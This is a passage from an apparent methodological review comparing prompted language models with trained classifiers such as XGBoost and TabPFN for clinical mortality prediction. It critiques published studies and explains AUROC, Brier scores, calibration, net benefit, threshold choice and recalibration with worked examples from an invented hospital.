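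They compared these models with two more elaborate designs. One was CLMBR, a neural network pretrained on sequences of hospital codes, with a trained classifier on top. The other was a pipeline in which a language model, Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, summarized the patient's record and a smaller text model, trained on labelled patients, predicted the outcome from the summary. The eight tasks came from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark. Three concerned hospital operations (a long stay, a transfer to intensive care, and readmission), and the other five were to predict whether a patient would be first diagnosed with a disease, such as pancreatic cancer or lupus, within a year.

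With each patient's earliest label, the count-based models had the best AUROC on five tasks and the pipeline on three. The count-based models had the best area under the precision-recall curve on six tasks and the pipeline on two. When Gao and colleagues used each patient's latest label, they left out readmission because it had become too rare. The count-based models then had the best AUROC on four of the seven remaining tasks, the pipeline on two and CLMBR on one.

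The count-based models' five-to-three lead is narrow, and chance alone could easily produce it. But they reached it with much less information about each patient's history, since the counts ignore the order of events within each period. The published comparison shows only the best version of each design. The researchers could choose from two language models and two text classifiers for the pipeline, but only from LightGBM and TabPFN for the counts. If they picked the best versions by test score, this favoured the pipeline.

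The pipeline's last step is a classifier trained on labelled patients, so the benchmark is relevant to which approach produces the best system when such labels are available. It is not evidence that a language model without local labels performs nearly as well as a good count-based model.

### A budget for the prompt

The language model deserves the same care as the trees, but the two kinds of work are hard to compare. A computer can try 200 settings for the trees overnight, whereas somebody has to think of each new prompt. Giving both sides the same number of attempts would therefore make little sense. What the team can match is working time and access to labelled patients, and it should record everything else. For a replacement study at the invented hospital, the record might look like this:

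| | Trained classifiers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used for learning | 8,000 | None |
| Patients used for choosing settings or prompts | The same 8,000, by cross-validation | 1,000 |
| Alternatives tried | 4 kinds of classifier, 200 settings in total | 2 language models, 20 prompts each |
| Working time | 10 days | 10 days |
| Computing | 6 hours on one server | 40,000 calls |

Ideally, different people work on the language model and the trained classifier, and each wants their own side to win. Researchers who have invented a new prompting method have a reason to spend far more time on the prompt than on the classifier, and someone who sells a trained classifier has the opposite incentive.

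A hospital without labelled data could not use 1,000 patients with known outcomes to choose its prompt, so the team should also report the score of the prompt it wrote before looking at any outcomes. If that first prompt has an AUROC of 0.77 and the final one 0.80, such a hospital should expect something closer to 0.77.

In an equal-data study, prompt design can draw only on the same small set of labelled patients. With 20 labelled patients, the team could put 19 in the prompt, predict the outcome of the 20th, and repeat this for every patient and every wording. But with two deaths among the 20, the measured differences between prompts would be mostly noise. It is simpler to write one sensible prompt in advance and keep it. Bigan and Dufour used one standard wording for each dataset and describe no search for a better one.

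Tuning a classifier on so few patients has the same weakness. Bigan and Dufour tuned theirs by leaving out one patient at a time. In their sample prompt for sepsis, only one of the ten example patients died. When the researchers left out that patient, only survivors remained, so they set the predicted probability to 0.5. The patient who died therefore got the same score under every setting, and tuning could not favor settings that better identified dying patients. With so few patients, TabPFN or a strongly penalized logistic regression with settings fixed in advance may be a stronger baseline than a carefully tuned model.

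### Choosing the example patients

The obvious choice of examples for a few-shot prompt is the random sample that the classifier learns from. Both sides then have the same information, and an unrepresentative sample affects them both. The team can shuffle the examples for some development patients to check whether the order affects the predictions. It should also consider the mix of outcomes, because a prompt with ten deaths and ten survivors may imply that half of all patients die, which could raise every predicted risk.

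Some teams choose different examples for each new patient. Software searches the development set for the five most similar patients and adds them to the prompt with their outcomes. Each prompt contains only five examples, but the search has access to 8,000 labelled patients, so the reported number should be 8,000. This design should be compared with a classifier trained on all 8,000.

As a control, the hospital can also find the 50 most similar development patients and use their death rate as the predicted risk, without using a language model. If this predicts as well, the language model adds nothing beyond the search. Similar examples do not always help. In Zhan and colleagues' study of discharge summaries, including them made language models predict death less often but did not improve the predictions.

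### Evidence from 10 to 50 patients

Bigan and Dufour provide the most careful published learning curve for this kind of comparison. They follow Hegselmann and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed language models as a way to make predictions from tables with few labelled rows. Bigan and Dufour tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on three tasks:

| Task | Patients available | With the outcome | Features |
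|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days in emergency patients with sepsis | 1,205 | 191 | 20 |
| Spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes | 462 | 258 | 8 |
| Acute promyelocytic leukemia, as opposed to acute myeloid leukemia | 584 | 72 | 10 |

For each task, they drew nine separate training sets of 10, 20 or 50 patients and tested every model on 400 others. This reverses ordinary cross-validation, which trains on most of the data and tests on a small part. It let them imitate a clinic with very few patients and still measure performance on a fairly large test set. The trained models were logistic regression, a random forest, LightGBM, and two models pretrained on synthetic tables, TabPFN and TabICL.

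With ten labelled patients, the language models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the task. The conventional models needed about 50 patients to do as well. With ten patients, both language models were significantly better than every conventional model on all three tasks. With 20, this was still true for sepsis and gastric cancer but not for leukemia. The abstract reports that the language models had an advantage at "training sizes below 50 patients", but the researchers tested no size between 20 and 50, so it is uncertain where the advantage ends.

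The language models' performance also depended much less on which patients they were given. Across the nine training sets, the standard deviation of their AUROC was between a half and a fifteenth of that of the conventional models. This stability is valuable to a clinic, which has only one set of patients to use. But it leaves open how much the language models learned from the examples, because a model that ignored them would have the same AUROC with every training set. A zero-shot result would have helped to settle this, but the published curve starts at ten patients.

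To find out where the language models' advantage came from, Bigan and Dufour removed all medical context from the prompts. They replaced variable names with codes such as C0 and C1, standardized the numbers, removed the units, and called the outcomes 0 and 1. The language models then did only about as well as the conventional ones, which supports the idea that medical knowledge produced the advantage. It is also impressive that a general-purpose language model could find patterns in numbers without context about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose.

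They also removed or altered parts of the context one at a time, with 10 and 20 example patients. Removing only the units made no difference, perhaps because the models could infer them from the values in the examples. Units still matter in a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples. Replacing or swapping the variable names clearly lowered the AUROC for sepsis and leukemia, but only slightly for gastric cancer. Most of the gastric cancer features were categories such as "T2" or "T3", which are recognisable as tumour stages even under the wrong heading.

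Both authors work at TinyPred, a company in Paris, and may have a commercial interest in prediction from small datasets. That is no reason to dismiss the study, which used a strong set of conventional models, but an independent replication would be useful. It should include newer language models, since the two tested date from 2024. It should also include a task with hundreds of columns, because a language model has a good chance of knowing what each feature means for the patient when there are only 8 to 20 well-known ones.

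### ClinicRealm's ten-patient comparison

ClinicRealm appears to extend this finding to MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted death in hospital from structured records better than all 11 of the models they had trained on ten patients. The best of the trained models was AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital records. The table gives the AUROCs from the final version of the study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*.

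| Model | Local training patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, optimized prompt | None | 0.762 |
| GPT-4o, optimized prompt with example cases | None | 0.860 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.813 |
| AdaCare | 10 | 0.800 |
| AdaCare | 8,750 | 0.943 |

GPT-5 was newer and generally stronger than GPT-4o, but it led AdaCare trained on ten patients by only about 0.01. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so even GPT-4o's lead of 0.06 is imprecise. On readmission, GPT-5 scored 0.657, far below the 0.825 of a fully trained neural network.

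GPT-4o's result also depends on the example cases in its prompt. Without them, it scored below the ten-patient AdaCare. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 0.860 as a zero-shot result, although the prompt that produced it used in-context learning. An earlier version of the prompt contained one worked example, a 52-year-old woman who was fully alert throughout, with brief reasoning and a suggested risk of 0.3. The 0.3 is a sample answer, not a recorded outcome, so the prompt may have used no labelled patient. But the example showed GPT-4o how to reason and what a low-risk patient's score should look like, so "one worked example" would be a more accurate description than "zero-shot".

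The set of trained classifiers was weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues included four models based on decision trees and seven neural networks, but left out logistic regression and TabPFN, two of the best candidates for learning from ten patients. The tree models also did suspiciously badly. In an earlier version of the results, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.646 after training on all 8,750 patients, which was lower than AdaCare's after training on ten. With all 8,750 patients, CatBoost had an AUROC of 0.712 and a basic neural network for sequences reached 0.918.

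Such a gap is hard to explain by the algorithms alone. When Lee and colleagues predicted death from MIMIC-IV records, their XGBoost model reached 0.902 with at most 1,000 labelled admissions, although the inputs were different. A more likely cause is the way the trees received the data. Each record in ClinicRealm is a series of daily measurements, which a neural network can read in order, but trees need a single row with columns that summarize each series. The main text does not explain how the researchers made that row. It describes a search over learning rates for the neural networks but no tuning of the trees.

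Zhu and colleagues also filled gaps in the trained models' inputs with the last recorded value, but they left the gaps in the language models' inputs and added units and reference ranges. As a result, only the language models could use the fact that staff had stopped measuring something.

The ten training patients were five who died and five who survived. About 8% of the patients in the training set died, so somebody would have to check around 60 records to find five deaths. The published uncertainty intervals come from resampling the test patients, so they do not show how much the trained models' scores would change with a different ten training patients. Bigan and Dufour found the choice of training patients to be a large source of variation.

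The results were different on the study's other structured dataset, which covers 485 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. CatBoost predicted their survival with an AUROC of 0.994 after training on ten of them. A hospital therefore can't choose between models based only on how little data it has. Ten patients may be enough if one or two laboratory values separate those who die from those who survive.

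In both mortality tasks on structured records, the records run to the end of the stay, and Zhu and colleagues call the tasks retrospective. For long stays in MIMIC-IV, the models received the final seven days in detail, so their input included the last vital signs of patients who died. AdaCare's AUROC of 0.943 therefore measures how well it identifies patients who have already died. AdaCare would probably not reach that score, nor GPT-4o its 0.860, if they had to predict death on the first day of the stay.

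The highest scores in ClinicRealm come from free-text discharge summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.979 and GPT-5 reached 0.976 in identifying patients who had died. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased", but the summaries were written after the outcome, so these scores are not evidence of prediction. The researchers acknowledge the timing and describe the task as document classification.

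A better test used notes from the first 24 hours of stays in MIMIC-III. Without local training, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908 and GPT-5 scored 0.898, ahead of 0.880 for GatorTron, a clinical text model that the researchers had fine-tuned. But the fine-tuned models could read only the first 512 tokens of each patient's notes, while the prompted models could read up to 8,192. A day's notes from doctors and nurses can easily exceed 512 tokens, so GatorTron may have missed most of them. The prompted models did better in this setup, but the comparison does not show that they would if both sides read the same text.

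### Where prompting ends and supervised learning begins

Many systems in this literature contain a language model but also learn from local outcomes, as a trained classifier does. Readers cannot tell this from the language model's name, so it is useful to ask which part of the system learned from labelled patients, and from how many.

| Design | What learns from local outcomes | Labelled patients to report |
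|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Nothing | Those used to choose the prompt, if any |
| Few-shot prompt with fixed examples | Nothing permanent, but the model reads the examples each time | The examples, plus those used to choose the prompt |
| Few-shot prompt with similar patients | The same, with new examples for each patient | Everyone in the pool that the software searches |
| Language model as encoder | A classifier that uses the model's internal numbers as columns | The whole training set |
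| Language model as summarizer | A text classifier that reads the summaries | The whole training set |
| Fine-tuned language model | The language model's own weights | The whole training set |

An encoder turns the patient's text into an embedding, a long list of numbers taken from inside the language model. The team then trains an ordinary classifier on these numbers. The language model's weights stay fixed, as they do with a prompt, but the prediction comes from a classifier trained on local outcomes, so the method is supervised learning.

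ClinicRealm uses Qwen2.5-7B in all three ways. On the discharge summaries, an earlier version of the results gives it an AUROC of 0.645 as an encoder, 0.884 with a prompt and 0.890 after fine-tuning. A review that listed only one of these scores could therefore make the model look poor or good. The encoder also read only the first 512 tokens, so its low score does not mean that encoders are bad in general.

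Huet-Dastarac and colleagues tested one of these designs but drew a conclusion about language models in general. They compared LightGBM, TabPFN and three fine-tuned language models on 13 health datasets, with 50 or 350 training records and 10,000 test records each, and concluded that language models are not reliable as standalone classifiers for small datasets. The language models were DistilGPT2 and two Llama models with one and eight billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The researchers did not test a prompt with clinical instructions. Their result does not contradict that of Bigan and Dufour, who prompted much larger models without changing their weights.

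The study also shows how much the strength of the trained classifiers matters. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues augmented the training sets for LightGBM and TabPFN with artificial patients. They tried adding from 5 to 10,000 and kept the number that worked best on 10,000 further patients with known outcomes. The "50-record" models therefore drew on 10,050 labelled records. The language models got no augmentation because the necessary fine-tuning would have taken 360 days on one graphics processor. The researchers acknowledge that the tuning was not fully symmetric.

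The table shows each model's lead in AUROC over the fine-tuned language models. The second and fourth rows are estimates of the lead without augmentation, calculated from the published averages by subtracting the average gain due to augmentation.

| Model | Lead with 50 records | Lead with 350 records |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM with augmentation | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| LightGBM without augmentation | −0.013 | 0.021 |
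| TabPFN with augmentation | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| TabPFN without augmentation | 0.086 | 0.043 |

With 50 records, LightGBM's lead disappears. A study with plain LightGBM as its only trained classifier could have reported that fine-tuned language models are slightly better on very small datasets. TabPFN keeps nearly all of its lead without artificial patients or the extra 10,000 labels.

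## Measuring ranking, calibration and decisions

Hospitals may use predicted risks to sort patients so that a senior doctor sees the sickest first, to tell a family how high the risk is, or to send an alert when the risk passes a set level. Sorting requires only the right order, but quoting a risk requires an accurate number, and an alert also needs a sensible threshold. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so the comparison needs more than one score.

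Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of decision quality such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same list.

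### Ranking

AUROC is calculated by pairing every patient who died with every patient who survived. It is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died, with ties counting half. The invented test set has 200 deaths and 1,800 survivors, which make 360,000 pairs. If there are no ties, trees with an AUROC of 0.86 rank 309,600 pairs correctly, and a language model with an AUROC of 0.80 ranks 288,000 correctly.

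The size of the predicted risks does not affect the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then appear not to need advanced surgery.

Like AUROC, average precision uses only the order of the patients, but it also depends heavily on how common the event is. Precision at a given position in the ranking is the share of deaths among the patients ranked there or higher. Average precision is the mean of these values over the positions of the patients who died. Suppose a cutoff flags 80% of the patients who died and 20% of survivors. In the invented test set, that is 160 patients who died and 360 survivors, so precision is 31%. At the same rates, precision would be 8% if only 40 of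 the 2,000 patients had died and 80% if 1,000 had. A model that ranks patients at random has an average precision close to the event rate.

Average precision can be misleading when compared across datasets with different outcome rates. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for a model that predicts survival in patients with sepsis and 0.89 for one that predicts death within 48 hours in intensive care. Yet the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is 0.97 for the sepsis model and 0.43 for the intensive care model. Patients survived in 92.6% of the sepsis admissions, so random scores would already give about 0.93. Death followed only 4.6% of the intensive care days, so random scores would give about 0.05 there.

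Van Calster and colleagues advise against average precision because it mixes ranking with usefulness and does not count true negatives directly. Average precision can still reveal changes at the top of a ranking that barely affect AUROC, as the leakage examples showed. A team that reports it should state the event rate and compare only models scored on the same patients.

### The Brier score and the constant prediction

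The Brier score measures how far the risks are from the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of patients, pᵢ is a patient's predicted risk, and yᵢ is 1 for death and 0 for survival. Lower is better. Now suppose a program ignores the record and gives every patient in the invented test set a risk of 0.10:

(200 × 0.9² + 1,800 × 0.1²) / 2,000 = (162 + 18) / 2,000 = 0.09

This looks like a small error, but the program has no ability to rank. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

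A model can also rank patients perfectly but have a poor Brier score. If it gives 0.52 to everyone who dies and 0.48 to everyone who survives, its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score is 0.23, much worse than the constant prediction's.

For any event rate r, predicting r for everyone earns a Brier score of r × (1 − r). That is 0.25 when half the patients have the event and about 0.02 when 2% do. A low score for a rare event therefore proves little, and Brown and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.06 for GPT-3.5 alongside an AUROC near chance. The scaled Brier score makes the comparison explicit:

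scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r))

It is 0 for the constant prediction, 1 for perfect predictions, and negative for a model that does worse than the constant.

Trained classifiers can also do little or no better than predicting the event rate for everyone. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study from Vietnam, CatBoost had the lowest Brier score of the models tested, at 0.085. Predicting the 9.1% death rate for every patient would have scored 0.083. The test set contained only 13 deaths, so the difference between these scores means little, but the study doesn't show that CatBoost's predicted risks were better than that constant prediction. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports a similar result for 18 respiratory pathogens, with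 an average Brier score of 0.0838, compared with 0.0847 for the event rates alone.

The Brier score is still useful for comparing two models on the same patients. It is a proper score, meaning that no predicted risks can score better on average than the true risks. The team should report both models' scores beside the score of a constant prediction, which assigns every patient the same risk.

### Calibration

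A Brier score does not show whether a model's risks are too high, too low or too extreme. To see how the team would find out, suppose the language model gives only three different answers for the 2,000 test patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 70 | 25 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10% |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 75 | 25% |
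| All | 2,000 | 840 | 200 | 10% |

The death rate rises with the predicted risk and the AUROC is 0.69, so the answers contain information. But the model predicts 840 deaths when only 200 occur, and its Brier score is 0.23.

The calibration intercept measures whether the risks are too high or too low overall. The software estimates a in the equation

log-odds of death = a + log-odds of the predicted risk

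where the odds of a risk p are p / (1 − p). The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the risks are too high. In this example a is −2.57, so the team would have to divide every predicted odds by about 13 to get the right total number of deaths.

The calibration slope measures whether the risks are spread out too much or too little. The software now estimates two numbers:

log-odds of death = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

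The slope, b, is ideally 1. In the table, the predicted odds rise ninefold between the second and third rows, from 1:1 to 9:1, while the observed odds only triple, from 1:9 to 1:3. Since 3 is the square root of 9, the slope is 0.5. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

A calibration plot graphs predicted risk against the observed death rate. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve to a plot of grouped patients, because the look of a grouped plot depends on how the researcher forms the groups. They also warn that summary figures such as the expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed risks, don't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

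Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it had predicted.

Language models sometimes state a risk of exactly 0 or 1, which has no finite log-odds and so can't be used directly to estimate the calibration intercept and slope. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced 0 with 0.000001 and 1 with 0.999999 for this step. Researchers should report the replacement values they use, because these can affect the slope considerably if such answers are common.

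### From risks to decisions

To issue alerts, the hospital needs an operating threshold, the predicted risk above which the software flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of deaths it flags, and specificity is the share of survivors it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

The threshold should reflect the consequences of the decision. Suppose an alert brings a senior doctor to the bedside, and the staff will accept nine unnecessary visits for each visit to a patient who would otherwise die. They are then willing to act when at least one flagged patient in ten is at real risk, which is a threshold of 10%. Net benefit uses the same trade-off to weigh false alarms against deaths found:

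net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of flagged patients who died (true positives), FP is the number of flagged survivors (false positives), and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. The table compares four ways of flagging the invented test patients.

| Rule | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Net benefit at 10% |
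|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.80 | 160 | 360 | 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.06 |
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.55 | 190 | 810 | 0.095 − 0.405/9 = 0.05 |
| Flag everyone | 200 | 1,800 | 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.06 is equivalent to finding six deaths per 100 patients with no false alarms. The maximum net benefit is the death rate, 0.10. The second rule finds 30 more deaths than the first but adds 450 false alarms, which offset the benefit of finding 50 deaths.

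If the staff would accept 19 false alarms per death found, the threshold would be 5%. The same two sets of flags would then score 0.071 and 0.074, so the second rule would be slightly better. Because reasonable doctors disagree about such trade-offs, researchers often draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. For ADNEX, the range of 5% to 40% came from discussions with doctors from several countries.

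Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, ignores these trade-offs. In the invented test set, flagging nobody is 90% accurate, while the first rule is 80% accurate. Van Calster and colleagues show the problem in a simulation where they knew each patient's true risk. At a 10% threshold, the true risks were 41% accurate. A distorted version, with risks below 50% pushed towards 0 and the rest towards 1, was 74% accurate. Net benefit correctly ranked the true risks higher, at 0.231 versus 0.096. The F1 score has a similar weakness, and is the only one of the 32 measures that fails both of Van Calster and colleagues' tests for a good measure.

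### The brain haemorrhage study

The study by Kuo and colleagues shows how much a comparison can depend on the threshold. Its test set contained 435 intensive care patients, of whom 86 (19.7%) died in hospital. XGBoost and ChatGPT received the same 18 inputs, including pupil reflexes, consciousness scores and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. The researchers used the ChatGPT website in March 2026, when the option they selected corresponded to GPT-5.3 Instant.

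The study tested four prompts: zero-shot, few-shot with example patients, step-by-step reasoning, and examples combined with reasoning. It then calculated sensitivity and specificity at a cutoff of 0.5 and at a separate "balanced" cutoff for each model.

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 | Balanced cutoff | Sensitivity and specificity there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.581, 0.951 | 0.1555 | 0.826, 0.829 |
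| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 0.965, 0.560 | 0.86 | 0.756, 0.760 |
| Few-shot | 0.861 | 0.988, 0.380 | 0.86 | 0.756, 0.757 |
| Reasoning | 0.868 | 0.895, 0.649 | 0.88 | 0.756, 0.749 |
| Few-shot and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.895, 0.671 | 0.74 | 0.744, 0.757 |

XGBoost ranked the patients best, and its lead over each prompt was statistically significant. The four prompts' AUROCs were within 0.013 of one another, but their specificity at a threshold of 0.5 ranged from 0.38 to 0.67. Changing the prompt raised or lowered the scores but had little effect on the order of the patients.

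A shared cutoff of 0.5 puts the models at very different operating points. At that cutoff, XGBoost flagged about 67 patients and zero-shot ChatGPT flagged about 237. ChatGPT did better on missed deaths, with three to XGBoost's 36, while XGBoost did better on accuracy, with 88% to ChatGPT's 64%. These differences are weak evidence of which model's scores are more informative about the patients, because either model could flag more or fewer patients with a different cutoff.

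The choice of cutoff can change which model has the higher net benefit. If nine false alarms do as much harm as one correctly predicted death does good, the published figures give a net benefit of about 0.15 for the zero-shot prompt and 0.11 for XGBoost at the cutoff of 0.5. At the balanced cutoffs, the net benefit is 0.13 for the zero-shot prompt and 0.15 for XGBoost.

Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration, and they caution against treating the different cutoffs as direct evidence of miscalibration. But the zero-shot risks were too high overall. If about 237 patients each had a predicted risk of at least 50%, their risks add up to at least 118 expected deaths, yet only 86 of all 435 patients died. It is unknown how the error varied between low-risk and high-risk patients.

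All the example patients in the few-shot prompt had died, which may have encouraged ChatGPT to predict death. The number of patients it flagged at the 0.5 threshold rose from about 237 with the zero-shot prompt to about 301 with the few-shot prompt. This comparison does not show how a representative set of examples would affect the predictions. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, with all 435 patients in a single web session, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary between runs. They could not identify the exact model version.

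### Choosing thresholds on the development set

Kuo and colleagues say they derived their balanced cutoffs from the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. But not all of the published cutoffs maximize the index. For the zero-shot prompt, it is 0.516 at the balanced cutoff of 0.86 and 0.525 at a cutoff of 0.5. The balanced cutoffs look more like the points where sensitivity and specificity are about equal.

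Maximizing the Youden index would not have been a good way to choose a clinical threshold anyway. Van Calster and colleagues explain that it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which in effect sets the threshold at the event rate. Staff may want a threshold well below the event rate when deciding on an inexpensive extra visit, and well above it when deciding on a dangerous treatment.

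The study also does not describe running ChatGPT on the training patients, so ChatGPT's cutoffs probably came from the test patients. Choosing cutoffs that way is another form of tuning on the test set, and it usually makes sensitivity and specificity look somewhat too good. That would have helped ChatGPT here, but it still did worse than XGBoost at the balanced cutoffs.

Yang, Cao and colleagues used a sounder procedure. They used age, sex and scores on other questionnaires to predict which students at a Chinese university would reach the cutoff on a depression questionnaire. They chose each model's threshold using 391 development students and applied it unchanged to 2,186 test students. The thresholds were 0.38 for prompted GPT-5.4 mini, 0.50 for prompted Gemini 3 Flash and 0.174 for XGBoost.

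The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for students above and below the questionnaire's cutoff:

| Threshold rule | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every model | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.674 |
| Highest Youden index on development students | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.660 |

XGBoost scored 0.738 with a third rule, which was designed to reach a specificity of at least 80% on the development students. XGBoost can therefore look clearly worse than the language models or about as good, depending on the rule.

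Thresholds chosen on the development set lowered two of the three scores. This is unsurprising because the thresholds maximized a different measure, only 64 of the 391 development students (16%) had the outcome, and the outcome was more common among the test students (24%). The lower scores do not justify choosing thresholds on the test set. They are more realistic, because a hospital would face the same uncertainty when it set a threshold on past patients and applied it to future ones.

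The team at the invented hospital first agrees on how many false alarms are acceptable, which gives a threshold of 10%. If a model is well calibrated, the team can apply this threshold directly to its predicted risks. Otherwise, the team can choose the raw-score cutoff that gives the highest net benefit among development patients. A raw score of 0.70 from the language model might correspond to 0.10 from the trees. The team fixes both cutoffs before opening the test set.

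If staff can visit only a limited number of patients, the team can instead choose a cutoff for each model that flags the same share of development patients, say 15%. The team can then simply compare the number of deaths among the patients each model flags, as long as both models also flag similar numbers of test patients.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the scale of a model's risks without changing the model itself. The usual method, Platt scaling or logistic recalibration, uses the equation for the calibration slope. The software estimates a and b on development patients and then converts every new risk:

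new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Suppose the language model's answers follow the same pattern among the development patients as in the calibration table, where a is −2.20 and b is 0.5. Recalibration then changes its answers of 10%, 50% and 90% to 3.6%, 10% and 25%, which match the observed death rates. The Brier score falls from 0.23 to 0.085. At a 10% threshold, the original answers flag every patient and give a net benefit of 0, while the recalibrated risks give 0.025.

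The AUROC stays at 0.69 because the conversion keeps the patients in the same order whenever b is positive. Recalibration therefore cannot fix poor ranking or separate patients who have the same score. The recalibrated Brier score of 0.085 is only slightly better than the constant prediction's 0.09.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found the same pattern in real models on a task outside medicine. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four language models without task-specific training by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three models trained on the task by at most 0.007. No model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. Much of the disadvantage in Brier score for the models without task-specific training therefore came from the scale of their answers, which a few labelled examples might correct, but these models still ranked cases less well than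 the trained ones.

Recalibration also assumes that new patients resemble the ones used to fit it. If mortality at the hospital doubles or the team changes the prompt, the old values of a and b may no longer be right. Even if new patients do resemble the earlier ones, a single curve corrects only the average error at each predicted risk. If a predicted risk of 20% is too high for young patients and too low for old ones, the errors can cancel out in the calibration plot. Van Calster and colleagues suggest plotting calibration separately for important groups.

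Another method, isotonic regression, can fit any curve that never falls. It can correct more complicated errors, but it needs more data and may give different patients the same risk. The team can choose between the two methods by cross-validation within the development set.

Fitting and scoring a recalibration on the same patients exaggerates how well it works. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX as an illustration, the predicted and observed numbers of malignant tumours matched exactly, because the method guarantees a match in the patients used to fit it. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, AUROC stayed at 0.911, and net benefit at a 10% threshold hardly changed. Accuracy at that threshold fell from 79% to 69%, which is another reason not to judge a model by its accuracy.

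Recalibration uses patients with known outcomes, so recalibrated results belong in a separate arm of the study. The invented hospital should first report the language model's original risks, which show what a hospital without labelled patients would get, and then the recalibrated risks, with the number of patients used to recalibrate them. It should recalibrate the trees in the same way, using predictions from cross-validation, because a model's predictions for its own training patients tend to be too confident.

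The number of labelled patients limits how precise recalibration can be. With 200 patients and 20 deaths, a 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from about 6.5% to 15%, so even the average of the recalibrated risks could be far from the true rate. With 8,000 patients and 800 deaths, the interval is 9.4% to 10.7%.

A hospital that knows its overall death rate but not individual outcomes can make a simpler correction by shifting all the log-odds equally until the average predicted risk matches that rate. In the example, this lowers the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.090. The predicted risks are still too extreme, however, because the highest group has a predicted risk of 41% but 25% of its patients died.

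### How class weighting and undersampling distort risks

The trained classifier's risks can also be badly wrong, often because of a choice made during training. When an event is rare, many researchers rebalance the data so that patients who had the event have more influence on training. Undersampling, for example, discards patients without the event. The invented hospital could keep all 800 development patients who died and a random 800 of the 7,200 who survived. Half of the remaining patients died, compared with 10% of the original group, so the classifier is trained to predict risks that are too high.

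Keeping one survivor in nine multiplies the odds of death by nine. A patient with a true risk of 10% (odds of 1:9) then appears to have a risk of 50% (odds of 1:1), and a true risk of 2% becomes about 16%. Class weighting has much the same effect without discarding any patients. If the software counts each death nine times when it adds up the training error, the fitted risks rise as if there had been nine times as many deaths.

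Andersen and colleagues measured the effect of rebalancing in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and again after undersampling, oversampling (copying patients with the event), and SMOTE, which creates artificial patients between similar real ones. AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, so rebalancing did not improve ranking. The Brier score typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

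In the model for death within 48 hours in intensive care, for example, undersampling barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.88 instead of 0.89, but raised the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. That is worse than the 0.044 obtained by predicting the event rate for everyone. The calibration intercept went from −0.05 to −3.16. This is close to the expected change, since balancing an event rate of 4.6% multiplies the odds by about 21, a shift of 3.0 in log-odds.

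Researchers disagree about how well recalibration repairs the calibration errors that rebalancing causes. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on rebalancing, cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always correct the errors. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that a single recalibration step removed the damage in five public datasets with almost no loss of AUROC, although the largest reduction in expected calibration error was 66%. It also found that dividing the odds by the known factor works after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial patients change more than the event rate.

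It is simpler to train on the original data and lower the threshold if the classifier flags too few patients. The review reports that, for logistic regression, moving the threshold improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity as much as rebalancing did.

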